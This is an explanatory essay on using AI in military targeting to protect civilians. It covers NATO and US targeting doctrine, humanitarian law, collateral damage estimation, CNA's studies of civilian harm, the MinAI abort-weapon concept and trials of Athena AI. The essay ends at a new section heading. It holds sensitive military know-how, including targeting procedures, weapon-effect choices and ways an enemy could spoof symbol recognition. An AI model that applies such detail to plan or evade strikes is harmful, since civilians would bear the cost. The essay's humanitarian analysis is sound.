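# AI for humanitarian benefit in war: protecting civilians, reforming targeting and the risk of hiding harm

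## How militaries choose targets and where AI comes in

Military targeting is the work of deciding what to attack in a war, when, and with which weapon. Militaries now use artificial intelligence (AI) software to sort drone footage and intercepted signals, propose targets and suggest how to strike them. In the air and missile campaign against Iran that began in February 2026, US forces used AI software to help pick targets, and by the White House's count they hit more than 13,000 in 38 days (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). Some researchers think such software could also spare civilians by catching mistakes that people make under pressure. Others doubt it, for reasons that concern armies as much as the software. Following the dispute requires knowing how a target gets onto a list and what the law requires of the people who put it there.

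### From a name on a list to a strike

The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* defines targeting as selecting and ranking targets and matching each one with a suitable response. Besides bombing, a response can be electronic warfare or persuading a third country not to sell the enemy satellite pictures.

NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) divides targeting into six phases, and the United States uses a very similar cycle. The cycle begins with the commander's aims and limits, within categories of target that the member governments have approved. Next, in target development, intelligence staff study how the enemy's forces work as a system, pick out the buildings, people and equipment that matter, and record what each one is, where it is and what it does. A board of operations, intelligence and legal staff, normally chaired by the commander,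 then validates the candidates by checking that a strike would be lawful and serve the commander's aims, and that the sources behind it are credible. Candidates that pass go onto the joint target list, or onto a restricted list if forces may attack them only under certain conditions.

In the third phase, specialists work out which lawful means would produce the effect the commander wants, and what else the weapon might hit. In the fourth, the commander decides, and the resulting ranked list is a formal order to attack. In the fifth, units plan and carry out the missions. In the sixth, analysts assess the damage and recommend whether to strike again. NATO also wants them to track civilian casualties to help reduce them in later operations. Legal advisers take part throughout, but only to advise, and the commander remains responsible. Staff must keep formal records of the decisions and the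 advice, especially in the second and fourth phases.

This process can be slow, even for a site that analysts have known about for years. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes the American practice, based on interviews with former military officials. US Central Command, the headquarters for operations in the Middle East, maintains a list of targets that the United States has compiled over decades, and military lawyers scrutinise it. Reviewers look at the targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice something odd, they can have the target examined more closely with software that compares satellite images pixel by pixel.

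Deliberate targeting is used when there is time to put the target into a plan. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that turn up too late for the plan, usually within the current 24 hours of operations. Some are already on a list, and staff have done part of the work. Others are unexpected, and staff have to develop, validate and rank them on the spot. The U.S. Air Force warns against equating deliberate targeting with fixed targets and dynamic targeting with moving ones, since planners can schedule an attack on a mobile launcher, and a building can become a target within the hour. The two methods differ in how much time there is for checks. For the most urgent targets, NATO accepts that commanders may have to run a higher risk. Troops in close combat work outside these procedures.

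### What the law requires

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict, governs how wars are fought. Three of its rules bear directly on targeting.

The rule of distinction permits attacks only on military targets. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) summarizes these as combatants, other fighters, civilians while they take a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives such as an ammunition depot.

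An attack on a lawful target must also be proportionate. The civilian harm the attacker expects must not be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage" anticipated. Both are forecasts, so a strike can comply with this particular rule and still kill many people whom nobody expected to be there. The law gives no number or formula for "excessive", so a commander has to judge it case by case.

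The third rule requires precautions in attack. Those who plan a strike must choose weapons and methods that avoid civilian harm or at least keep it low. They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and they must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions sets out these duties, but Henckaerts's study of customary humanitarian law lists the duties to assess expected harm and to call off such an attack as binding in civil wars as well as in wars between states.

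NATO takes "feasible" to mean what is practicable in the circumstances, with the information reasonably available at the time. On that reading, what the duty requires can change with technology. If software made a check quick and easy that used to take a week, a commander would find it harder to argue that the check was not feasible.

Allies also disagree about what to do when verification leaves doubt about a target. Under NATO doctrine, commanders should presume that an object normally in civilian use is not contributing to military action. The United States entered a reservation against that sentence, arguing that customary law contains no such presumption and that applying one might require more certainty than combat allows. Two allied officers could therefore draw different conclusions from the same uncertain result.

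### The no-strike list and the damage estimate

Staff apply these rules in practice using two tools. One is the no-strike list, a military's record of places that it must not attack. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff set out how American forces build and use the list in *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), which a 2018 version has since replaced. NATO has no method of its own for estimating collateral damage and uses the American one. Analysts enter each protected site in a central database with its function, its coordinates and, ideally, its outline. The core categories include hospitals, schools, refugee camps, waterworks, dams and religious buildings. Allies and other government agencies can nominate sites, and a command may add an unconfirmed site immediately if it seems to be at risk.

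Staff compare the no-strike list with the target lists whenever one of them changes, and they check every target against the latest no-strike list before an attack, including targets that come up at short notice. A protected site can become a lawful target, for example if the enemy stores weapons in a school. A senior commander must take the site off the no-strike list before anyone strikes it, except in urgent cases or when troops are under fire. The check can find only what someone has entered, so it will miss a school that nobody has recorded as a school.

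The other tool is the collateral damage estimate, a forecast of the civilian harm that a strike may cause. It comes down to five questions:

- Has someone positively identified the target?
- Are there civilians or protected objects within reach of the weapon's effects?
- Would another weapon, or another way of attacking, spare them and still do the job?
- How many civilian casualties would the attack probably cause?
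- Would that be excessive for the advantage expected, and does a higher commander need to decide?

Much of the work goes into the third question. With a delayed fuse, a bomb can bury itself before it explodes, so the ground absorbs most of the fragments. Changing the aim point or direction of approach may also keep a neighbouring house out of danger. If the casualty forecast still exceeds the operation's cut-off, the proposal goes to senior review.

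The Joint Chiefs of Staff acknowledge that the estimate leaves a lot out. It assumes that weapons work as designed, and it does not count pedestrians or passing cars that nobody could have predicted. Tank guns and many other direct-fire weapons need no estimate. The instruction cautions commanders against treating the figures as "ground truth".

A more important gap for the argument about AI is that analysts estimating damage largely take the target's identity as settled. In 2015 the Joint Chiefs reworded the first of the five questions to clarify that identification is not primarily the damage analyst's job. They also required that the imagery behind an estimate be no more than 90 days old, or 180 days with a waiver if nothing nearby seems to have changed, but added that this does not imply a schedule for updating the underlying databases. A staff can therefore carefully forecast the harm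 around a building and still be wrong about what the building is.

Misidentification occurs when an attacker mistakes civilians or a civilian place for a military target and attacks them. For example, a drone crew mistakes farm tools for rifles and fires on the men carrying them. Collateral damage is harm to civilians from an attack on a real military target, as when a bomb destroys an arms depot and kills the family next door. The Joint Chiefs define collateral damage as "unintentional or incidental" injury or damage, which is broad enough to cover both cases, but the remedies are different. Using a smaller bomb may save the family next door to the depot, but it does little for farmers who have been mistaken for fighters.

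The civilian harm rate is the share of strikes that harm civilians. If 5 strikes in 100 harm civilians, the rate is 5 per cent, whether they kill 5 people or 50.

### What the software does

An AI decision-support system analyses data and suggests options to people, such as possible targets, but does not itself attack. Militaries used computers in targeting long before AI. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of a program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed, and returns the same answer each time for the same figures. Newer systems learn statistical patterns from large amounts of data, and it is often hard to reconstruct how they reached a given output. *Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025) groups their uses into combining intelligence from many sources, recognising patterns such as enemy movements,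 and predicting how a strike or battle might turn out.

The Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the US military, does some of each. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to search drone footage for possible militant hideouts. The system now also takes in radar signals, satellite imagery, electronic communications and other data. Klare quotes Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, as saying that it replaces "eight or nine systems" with one screen, on which a commander can select a target and choose how to strike it by clicking. Anthropic's language model, Claude, became part of the system in late 2024 and, according to Albergotti, scans and summarises relevant documents. The US military has since barred Anthropic, which had refused to work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and has brought in OpenAI and other companies.

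Set against the six phases, the functions that Klare and Albergotti describe fall roughly as follows.

| Phase | What Maven offers | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Aims and guidance | No role that either account mentions | What the campaign is for and what is off limits |
| Target development | A combined picture of the battlefield; suggested targets; lists by type, ranked by importance | Whether each target is valid and lawful |
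| Capabilities analysis | Suggested munitions, fuel needs, line of attack and best-placed unit | Which option to recommend, and whether the damage estimate is sound |
| Commander's decision | Courses of action to choose from | Whether the expected civilian harm is excessive; whether to approve |
| Execution | Selection of a strike package on the same screen | Whether the target still checks out; whether to call off the attack |
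| Assessment | Review of damage reports; new target lists within minutes | Whether to strike again; what happened to civilians |

The right-hand column lists what doctrine requires people to do, which may not be what happens in a busy headquarters. Klare writes only that officers "supposedly" review every target before a strike order goes out. The middle column also needs qualifying, because Albergotti reports that the military's AI is for now designed mostly to help with unknown or moving targets, and much less with fixed sites that analysts identified long ago. The school in Minab, Iran, that a US missile hit in February 2026 had once been part of such a site.

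With Maven, a person gives the order, so it is not an autonomous weapon. A draft definition from United Nations talks, which Dorsey reproduces, keeps that term for a weapon system that can identify or select a target and engage it without intervention by a human user. Dorsey thinks people take too much comfort from this difference because they assume a human will catch the software's mistakes, while recent wars show a risk that such systems take over the selection of targets in practice. Nadibaidze and colleagues similarly worry that the word "support" implies the software strengthens human judgement, when it may sometimes weaken it.

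How much any of this could help civilians depends on why they are harmed. A techno-solution is a technical fix for a problem whose causes are largely political or institutional. An example is a better map for an army that employs nobody to keep the map up to date.

Researchers have taken three main positions on whether AI can fix problems in targeting. Some hold that it can save lives by catching human mistakes before a strike. Others argue that it will help only as part of a wider reform of how armies choose targets and who is held responsible for errors. The most sceptical argue that the promise of precision is itself harmful because it makes violence easier to accept.

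## The case that AI can catch human mistakes before a strike

Protective AI is AI meant only to recognise people and objects that an attacker must spare, and to warn or stop the attacker. Its advocates argue that when armed forces try to obey the law, most of the civilians they harm are harmed by mistake, and the same few mistakes keep recurring. Software might detect some of these mistakes in time. The main evidence comes from CNA, a nonprofit organisation that runs a research centre for the US Navy. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022) combines CNA's analyses of about 2,000 incidents in which military operations harmed civilians, and looks for causes that AI could address.

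### How the mistakes happen

CNA's work on civilian harm grew out of its study of friendly fire, which caused a significant share of American casualties in the 1991 Gulf War. Its analysts learned to reconstruct such incidents from investigation reports, digital records of weapons and data links, and press coverage. In one case from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a pilot linked correct information about a threat to the wrong place and hit both civilians and friendly forces there. The analysts then applied the same method to shootings at checkpoints and by convoys in Iraq, to operations in Afghanistan from 2009, and later to Syria, Somalia and the Saudi-led coalition's war in Yemen.

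The method was tested in practice in Afghanistan, where US and international forces had tried to reduce civilian harm between 2006 and 2008 but the number of incidents kept rising. After the 2009 analysis, headquarters changed its rules for air strikes and checkpoints, and civilian harm fell by 20 per cent within a year. Other things in the war were changing too, so the new rules may not explain the whole fall, but Lewis and Ilachinski report that harm per operation also fell where it could be measured.

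They think the earlier efforts failed because commanders misunderstood the problem and assumed it was collateral damage. In about half the Afghan cases the cause was misidentification, which precision-guided bombs do not prevent.

Lewis and Ilachinski divide misidentification into two kinds. In a misperception, civilians look or behave like a threat. At some checkpoints, for example, soldiers warned drivers with green lasers. The drivers took green to mean "go", and the soldiers fired when the drivers did not stop. In a misassociation, information about a real target becomes attached to civilians, as when a surveillance crew following a fighter's car mistakenly starts following a civilian's.

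Collateral damage also has several causes. Sometimes the attacker foresaw the harm and accepted it, but in most of the cases CNA reviewed, nobody had expected any. People were out of sight inside a building, arrived after the damage estimate, or walked into the area just before the strike. In other cases the weapon missed, its effects spread to neighbouring buildings, or it set off a second explosion. CNA's 2023 summary *Emerging Technologies and Civilian Harm Mitigation* lists 12 such pathways and argues that AI could at least partly mitigate each.

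This is an unusually large body of evidence on how civilians come to harm, but CNA studied only incidents that ended in harm. To judge how well warning software would work, one would also need to know how often strikes that harmed no civilians looked the same on the screen, because those strikes would cause the false alarms. The figure of one half comes from a war against fighters without uniforms and might be lower in a war against a regular army.

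The argument also doesn't cover forces that attack civilians on purpose. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (Devitt, Scholz and colleagues, 2021), which Lewis co-wrote, cites Russian and Syrian attacks on medical facilities as deliberate, but attributes the vast majority of the incidents that CNA analysed to human error.

### Four kinds of warning

Lewis and Ilachinski looked for tasks narrow enough for the AI of 2022. They left the redesign of whole operations to people, such as a unit's switch from air strikes to snipers. They thought software could support "tactical patience", which means taking more time to check when the situation allows it. In one of their examples, the crew of an attack helicopter sees two figures digging in a road and suspects that they are planting a bomb. The crew does not have to shoot at once, so they move to another angle and see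 that the figures are children.

They propose four tools as starting points, each aimed at a recurring mistake. One would alert the crew when civilians enter the target area. Such entries were among the leading causes of civilian harm in recent US operations, partly because drone operators often zoom in just before firing and lose sight of the surroundings. Crews in Afghanistan learned to zoom out again before deciding. Software could keep scanning the wider area while the crew concentrates on the target.

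Another tool would look for changes since the damage estimate, which may be made days or weeks before the attack. Lewis and Ilachinski found no standard process for checking whether anything relevant had changed in between. Software could compare the images used for the estimate with the latest ones and flag, say, two extra cars beside a building that analysts had believed to be empty.

A tool against swapped targets would check whether the vehicle on the screen is still the one the crew began to follow. The remaining tool would recognise protected symbols such as the red cross and red crescent, and alert the operator or a superior. A symbol is a reason to stop and check, though it doesn't prove that a site is protected, because a hospital can lose its protection and an enemy can misuse the sign. In 2015, US forces attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, run by the medical charity Médecins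 Sans Frontières. According to Devitt and colleagues, the hospital had reported its location, was on the no-strike list and displayed a red crescent.

These tools only partly match the findings. Half the Afghan cases were misidentification, but the alerts for new arrivals and for changes since the estimate mainly address collateral damage. The other two tools address misidentification only when a target has been swapped or carries a symbol. None of the four would correct the error if an observer mistook a farmer's tools for rifles.

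Elsewhere in the study, Lewis and Ilachinski suggest building a fuller picture of the civilian "pattern of life" for such cases, meaning where people in an area live, work and travel on ordinary days. Analysts could compare it with the intelligence about threats. This takes more work than spotting a red cross, because somebody has to collect the data first.

### The Kabul strike

On 29 August 2021, during the evacuation of Kabul, a US drone destroyed a car and killed ten civilians, including children. The United States announced that it had stopped a suicide bomber from ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State, on the way to the airport. The driver was an aid worker whose employer was registered with the US government's development agency.

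Lewis and Ilachinski examined the case while the US military was still investigating it. They saw signs of both main causes of harm. Observers had apparently misread the driver's appearance and behaviour, and other civilians had come close to the car. An alert about new arrivals might have given decision-makers more time to study the scene, especially if it had triggered an automatic pause. Evidence of a civilian pattern of life might also have cast doubt on whether the driver was a valid target, since the car had reportedly stopped at the aid organisation's premises that day. American analysts counted visits to suspected enemy locations as evidence against a driver, but had no matching process for visits to places that suggested the driver was harmless.

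The alert seems the weaker of these remedies. It could have spared the family, but it would not have shown that the driver was innocent, and commanders who believed that a bomb was about to reach a crowded airport might have fired anyway. The pattern of life addresses the cause of the error, but it would have worked only if somebody had entered the aid organisation's address and the people in charge had let one innocent stop count against a day of suspicion. Lewis and Ilachinski claim only that such tools could possibly have averted the harm.

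### A machine that may only forbid

CNA's tools would warn people, but Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, went further and proposed building a veto into the weapon itself. They were responding to campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons, arguing that such a ban could outlaw a missile able to recognise a red cross and abort its attack.

Under the proposal for "minimally just" AI, or MinAI, people choose the target in the usual way and pass it to the weapon. As the weapon approaches, its sensor examines the target area. If the software finds a protected symbol, a protected site or a person surrendering that the people who chose the target had not already taken into account, the weapon breaks off the attack and keeps a log for later review. The software cannot pick a target or decide that an attack is justified.

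Galliott and Scholz contrast MinAI with "maximally just" AI, which would work out everything that law and ethics permit or require, including lethal force. The most advanced attempt they knew of was the roboticist Ronald Arkin's "ethical governor", a prototype that tests each proposed lethal action against the laws of war and the rules of engagement. To do this well, a machine must judge proportionality, which is hard even for a commander, and an error could kill. A MinAI weapon has a much narrower task, and its mistakes can only stop an attack that people had already ordered or fail to stop it.

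An enemy could exploit such a weapon by painting a red cross on an ammunition truck. Galliott and Scholz reply that this is already illegal and that the Red Cross could help expose false markings. They also say that commanders who know about a false marking can order the attack anyway, since the weapon reacts only to what is unexpected. Devitt and colleagues add that good software would detect the conflict between a red cross and the outline of a tank.

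An enemy might also alter a real symbol so that software no longer recognises it. Researchers altered stop signs with marks that looked like wear, and an image classifier mistook every one for a speed-limit sign. Another team found no errors when the software first had to locate the sign in the scene, as a weapon would have to. Galliott and Scholz considered the danger exaggerated but wanted more research.

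Devitt, Scholz and their colleagues describe eight possible cases in which a person and a MinAI weapon assess the same target. Either the person or the weapon can prevent the attack.

| The target is | The person judges it | The machine classes it as | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected | Protected | Protected | No attack |
| Protected | Protected | Not protected | No attack, because of the person |
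| Protected | Not protected | Protected | No attack, because of the machine |
| Protected | Not protected | Not protected | Attack on a protected target |
| Not protected | Protected | Protected | Military aim missed; both are wrong |
| Not protected | Protected | Not protected | Military aim missed; the person is wrong |
| Not protected | Not protected | Protected | Military aim missed; the machine is wrong |
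| Not protected | Not protected | Not protected | Attack goes ahead |

The machine changes the result only when it classes a target as protected and the human does not. It then either saves lives or mistakenly stops an attack on a military target. Devitt and colleagues therefore describe it as a safety net that "doesn't detract from anything that a human would do". They expect such mistakes to be infrequent. They also treat an attack in the last row as lawful, but it would have to be proportionate as well.

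### A worked example

The table leaves out how often each combination occurs, and the value of the safety net depends on that. The following numbers are invented.

In a hypothetical example, a force plans 1,000 attacks, 20 of which would hit protected sites such as clinics. Its staff notice 16 of these and miss 4. The force adds a machine that correctly flags 75 per cent of protected sites and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 980 targets. If the machine's errors are independent of the staff's, it will catch on average 3 of the 4 sites they missed, reducing attacks on protected sites from 4 to 1 while raising 49 false alarms.

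This looks less impressive to the staff, who receive 52 warnings about attacks they were ready to approve, of which only 3, or about 1 in 17, are right. An officer who has followed up a dozen warnings and found nothing may begin to ignore them. Nobody can override a MinAI weapon in this way, but it would also stop 49 attacks on military targets, one of which might be a rocket launcher about to fire on a town. A commander might well ask the engineers for a less sensitive machine, which would also catch fewer clinics.

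The 75 per cent rate is an average over all 20 sites, but the software can prevent mistakes only at the 4 that people miss. CNA points out that modern battlefield sensors often work in infrared, where the colours of a protective symbol barely show. If the software analyses the same infrared picture as the crew, it may fail for the same reason. Its 5 failures could then include all 4 of the sites that people missed. It would still have a 75 per cent rate and raise 49 false alarms, but it would prevent none of the crew's mistakes. Software that uses a different sensor or different records from the crew's might prevent more mistakes than software with a higher rate.

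People may also check less carefully once the machine is running. It can only block a strike, not approve one, but a busy officer may take the absence of an alarm as permission. Experimenters have measured this kind of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. The table shows the effect that different degrees of carelessness would have.

| Invented case | Protected sites that people miss | Of these, caught by the machine | Protected sites hit |
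|---|---|---|---|
| No machine | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Unrelated failures, people as careful as before | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Machine fails on the same sites as people | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Unrelated failures, people miss twice as many | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Unrelated failures, people miss four times as many | 16 | 12 | 4 |
| People stop checking altogether | 20 | 15 | 5 |

If the machine's failures are unrelated to the staff's, carelessness would have to make the staff miss four times as many sites before the benefit disappeared. But when both fail on the same sites, the machine adds nothing to begin with, so every further staff lapse that it also misses leaves civilians worse off than they were without it.

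Anyone judging a real system would want to know how often it recognises sites that people miss, and how much less carefully people check when they have it.

### The Australian trials

The best-known attempts to build such a system are Australian. Scholz headed Trusted Autonomous Systems, a defence research centre that the Australian government funds, and two firms, Cyborg Dynamics Engineering and Skyborne Technologies, carried out trials for it. Devitt and colleagues describe software that draws a box around each object in a video and labels it. In pictures of a mobile military hospital, the software labelled the tents, the trucks and the red crosses on them. If the box around a red cross lay inside the box around a tent, a simple rule could be used to classify the tent as marked with a red cross.

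In trials of surrender recognition, the software picked out a person without a uniform holding a white flag, another with hands behind the head, and two people with their hands up and a rifle lying apart from them. Devitt and colleagues suggest that software could also follow the whole sequence in which someone holds a gun, drops it and raises both hands. Their pictures make it plausible that a machine can do the task, but they report no error rates, so the example above cannot be filled in with real numbers. Lewis and Ilachinski mention field experiments by Australian forces that showed symbol recognition was useful.

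Cyborg Dynamics turned the idea into a product called Athena AI. *Athena AI helps soldiers on the battlefield identify protected targets* (Bradley, 2021) recounts that the engineer and army reservist Stephen Bornstein took the concept from a paper by Scholz. He had in mind cases such as a gunship's attack on a hospital and a strike on fuel tankers in Afghanistan. Athena labels people and objects on a screen and shows the soldier which ones are off limits. It advises the operator, who makes the decision, so it is closer to CNA's warnings than to a MinAI weapon.

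*A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues, 2022) describes how the software was designed. A former military legal officer wrote scenarios in which soldiers must decide on limited information. Lawyers, ethicists and specialists in human behaviour then discussed how AI might help soldiers follow the law, and produced a 70-page framework that the team reviews every six months. The software gives a confidence level for each label, and operators need training in when to cross-check its output. These steps show care in the design, but testing and evaluation were still to come in 2022.

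In a 2025 interview with Inside Unmanned Systems, *Eyes at the Edge*, Bornstein described a later test by Australia's defence science agency. The participants were joint terminal attack controllers, who direct air strikes from the ground, and the exercise included civilians and protected people whose roles changed during it. Bornstein said that using Athena led to "both faster and more lawful decisions", but he gave no figures, and Athena was his own company's product.

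Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues at the University of New South Wales in Canberra got a less encouraging result. For *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, they put participants into simulated battlefield scenes in 2024 and asked them to shoot or hold fire, with or without Athena's labels. In simple scenes, where people felt sure of what they saw, the labels made no significant difference. The researchers conclude that some of the hope and some of the alarm about such tools may be misplaced. CNA's argument concerns crews who are under pressure and misread a poor picture, so this result does not refute it.

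Much of the case that AI can protect civilians comes from a small group of people. Scholz co-wrote the MinAI proposal, headed the centre behind the trials and wrote with both Devitt and Lewis, while Bornstein co-wrote the account of how his firm designed Athena ethically. This is common in a young field, but tests by outsiders on hard cases would be stronger evidence than anything in the record so far.

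### The claim that faster attack is humane

Some officers and companies go further than CNA and argue that using AI to find and strike the right target sooner is humane in itself, because fewer bombs go astray and the war ends earlier. *Designing Lawful Military AI* (Assaad and Dorsey, 2025) sums up the proponents' promise as more accurate operations and better compliance with the law.

*Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2025) quotes two retired American generals. David Deptula, who led air operations early in the Afghan war, recalled that restrictive rules once made US forces pass up a chance to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar. "How many people died because we didn't take them out that night?" he asked. In 2015, planners told him that approval for a target in Syria could take more than 45 days. If AI could vet targets faster and give commanders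 more confidence that no civilians were there, they might act in time. Houston Cantwell, the other general, argued that the aim in war is to kill the enemy first, and that doing so should reduce civilian deaths overall.

Palantir, Maven's developer, says its software allows both speed and care. Its "collateral concern check" searches the area around a proposed target for schools, hospitals and homes, using the no-strike list and any data the customer adds. Because the no-strike list can be out of date, the company's engineers suggest adding phone locations, aid workers' reports and recent photographs. Another tool can flag civilians who come near the target. This resembles what CNA proposed, and it is already part of a targeting product. The customer decides how far the search extends, which data it covers and how many checks to require.

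CNA supports part of the bolder claim. It rejects the idea that protecting civilians must make a force less effective, and reports from its operational data that work to avoid targeting mistakes can also help a force hit its intended targets. This supports the case for accuracy but doesn't show that speed saves civilians, and CNA itself often recommends waiting.

In 2010, Cantwell was flying an F-16 over Afghanistan when he saw an American convoy come under fire from buildings in a town. The rules allowed him to bomb the buildings, but he held back out of concern for nearby civilians, and a gunship with more suitable weapons arrived 15 minutes later. A US defence official told Air & Space Forces Magazine that using speed as an advantage brings "a much higher risk for civilians". Deptula did not expect to use such tools in a war with China, where a force might have to attack thousands of targets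 a day.

Armies' priorities will shape what the software does. Lewis and Ilachinski concede that they see no military choosing equipment for its value in protecting civilians. Forces often cite guided bombs as a protective measure, but they bought them to destroy targets more effectively. Lewis and Ilachinski write that whether anyone will build the tools CNA proposes is "a matter of will", and they call that will uncertain.

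Athena AI's marketing suggests how a firm adapts to such customers. Its sales sheet, *Athena Artificial Intelligence* (2023), lists faster links between sensor and weapon as the first benefit and better compliance with the law as the second. The same pressure can affect the software. Devitt (2022) warns that if engineers spend most of their time teaching a system to recognise military targets and little on protected objects, it will be worse at finding the people and places it should help to spare.

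## The case that AI helps only as part of a wider reform of targeting

Some people who promote protective AI don't expect it to work by itself. Devitt and colleagues, who described the MinAI veto as a safety net, warn in the same paper against viewing AI as "the naive techno-solution to harm in conflict". They want it to be one part of an overhaul of how militaries make targeting decisions and hold people to account for them. Lewis co-wrote both this paper and CNA's study of civilian harm, so support for the software and support for reform overlap. People disagree about how much the warning software would help an army that buys it and changes nothing else. Those who stress the software expect it to prevent some mistakes even then, but those who stress reform expect it to prevent few, because the army may ignore the warnings, feed the software old records, or never find out whether it works.

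### Awareness, intent and capability

Devitt and colleagues name three things a force needs to comply with IHL. Its decision-makers must know which people and objects are protected and where they are (awareness), mean to obey the law (intent), and be able to act on what they know (capability). Suppose software tells an artillery commander that a building on the target list is a clinic. The warning makes no difference if the commander doesn't care. Even a commander who does care may have no good way to spare the clinic with only inaccurate guns and while taking fire from the house next door.

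AI mainly supplies awareness, which is also the paper's main concern, but Devitt and colleagues acknowledge that awareness is ineffective without the other two. A weapon that can abort its own attack is a partial exception, since aborting is a capability, but someone still has to want such a weapon, pay for it and leave the abort function switched on.

Awareness in their sense includes knowing the extent of one's own ignorance. They argue that commanders who recognise the gaps in their knowledge are less likely to make foolhardy mistakes, and that the evidence for a strike should be stronger when the risk to civilians is greater. Software can attach a confidence level to a label, as Athena does, but whoever writes the rules of engagement, the orders that set out when troops may use force, must decide how much confidence is enough to bomb a house.

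### The civilian protection life cycle

In CNA's study, Lewis and Ilachinski give the fullest description of what an overhaul would involve. They found that a military can prevent harm at many points, not only when it decides to fire. Their civilian protection life cycle has seven stages, and an army that wants to drive fighters out of a town would go through them roughly as follows.

The cycle starts with the mission and mandate, when leaders set the aims, authorities and rules of engagement. They might decide to let the fighters leave the town and pursue them later, somewhere with fewer civilians. Software could compare the risks of each option, but leaders would still have to decide whether a slower victory is acceptable.

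During planning, staff study how the townspeople live and move, look for alternatives to air strikes, and place checkpoints where drivers will see them in time. Lewis and Ilachinski see a large role for AI in this work. They drew up a grid of 26 protective actions and 33 classes of AI, and marked each pair in which the AI could plausibly support the action. Working out the civilian pattern of life received 19 marks, more than any other action. Tactical patience came second with 18, though it belongs to the next stage, operational execution. The alerts for new arrivals and swapped vehicles would also work during that stage.

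In the assessment after a strike, staff try to establish whom they harmed. Software could sort reports from residents and aid groups or compare images from before and after. It can't detect who was inside a collapsed house, so somebody may have to go there or ask. The next stage is the response to the victims, which includes urgent medical care, amends and, where appropriate, an apology. Most of the marks at this stage are for language software and tools that use data from computer networks, such as maps built from residents' messages. Commanders and governments still decide whether to admit the harm and pay for it.

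In the learning and adapting stage, analysts look for patterns across incidents, and AI could help them search the data and build training simulations. The last stage, institutional capacity, covers the doctrine, training, organisation and equipment of the whole force. Lewis and Ilachinski leave it out of their grid.

Two learning loops connect the stages. In operational learning, a force uses what it finds out to change its practice during the same campaign, for example by moving a checkpoint that stands just behind a bend. In institutional learning, it uses those findings to change doctrine, training and equipment for later wars.

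Artillery doctrine shows why the institutional loop matters. Crews learn to fire their first rounds beyond the target, away from their own troops, then adjust back towards it. This makes sense on an empty battlefield, but in a city the first rounds may land on people nobody has noticed. Warning software would have to detect the danger every time a crew fired, whereas changing the doctrine would remove much of it at once.

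The loops can also be missing. Lewis and Ilachinski report that nobody calibrates the models behind collateral damage estimates against the results of actual strikes. An AI replacement for those models would have the same problem, because without records of what past strikes did, developers would have little to test its forecasts against.

The grid deserves some caution because Lewis and Ilachinski assigned all the marks themselves, and a mark means that a use is plausible, not that anyone has tested it. Every action received at least two marks, so the grid does little to separate good uses from poor ones. It also seems inconsistent with their own text, where they judge that finding tactical alternatives and shaping an operation are too open-ended for AI, yet each has 11 marks in the grid. They made that judgement in 2022, and Maven now offers commanders courses of action to choose from.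 The more lasting limit is probably authority, because a program may well draft a plan that lets the fighters leave town, but a commander has to accept it.

### Reforms that worked without AI

The main evidence for the reform position comes from Iraq and Afghanistan, where forces reduced civilian harm through counting, analysis and new orders. In Iraq, the multinational headquarters began in 2004 to track civilians its troops shot at checkpoints and from convoys. It recorded more than 500 such casualties in the first half of 2005. Senior leaders demanded a change, troops altered their tactics and procedures in mid-2005, and the number dropped significantly. CNA later found from the data that soldiers had misread drivers' behaviour and tended to fire at distances far greater than self-defence required. Lewis and Ilachinski suggest cheap remedies for checkpoints, such as signs, rumble strips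 and telling local people in advance what to expect.

In Afghanistan, the tracking began in late 2008 as a public relations measure to counter outside allegations. A spreadsheet recorded the date, place, unit, type of operation and number of civilians harmed. In 2009, a team led by CNA used these records to look for causes. Revised orders followed, then the 20 per cent fall within a year and further falls later.

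The headquarters had to correct its guidance several times. Its 2009 order told commanders to limit air strikes on residential compounds. Forces took more care with buildings but continued to bomb gatherings of people in the open, so the headquarters clarified the order. Analysts also noticed that some air strikes began in self-defence and continued after the danger had passed, without the approval required for an offensive attack. In other cases, a second strike on the same target hit people who had come to help the wounded, because the damage estimate for that strike was inadequate. New guidance addressed each problem. In January 2011, CNA saw civilian harm rates rising for several types of operation and alerted the headquarters. The headquarters quickly changed its practice, and both the rates and the numbers fell again.

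After warning shots harmed civilians in a few incidents, forces in Afghanistan banned them. Soldiers lost one of their few ways to warn drivers, and analysis showed that civilian harm increased overall. A new software alert could backfire in a similarly unexpected way, and an army that doesn't track civilian harm might not notice.

These before-and-after comparisons can't show how much of the decline in harm would have happened anyway, because neither war had a comparable force that kept its old rules. Commanders also tend to act when harm is at its worst, and some decline from a peak is likely whatever they do. Lewis and Ilachinski caution that the rate depends on the surroundings, the type of operation and whether the enemy deliberately endangers civilians. Several orders also changed at about the same time, so it is hard to attribute the decline to any one of them.

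The headquarters also put more resources into tracking harm in 2009. Better tracking usually finds more cases, so the real fall may have been larger than 20 per cent. Unreported harm is missing from the figures before and after the changes. CNA both recommended the changes and measured their effect. Later episodes strengthen the case somewhat, because harm fell more than once soon after the headquarters corrected a specific practice.

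The reform position is that AI will do little without reform. Iraq and Afghanistan suggest that reform can work without AI, but that does not show that AI needs reform to work. Better evidence would be cases in which the right information existed and the organisation failed to use it.

### Failures that better information would not have cured

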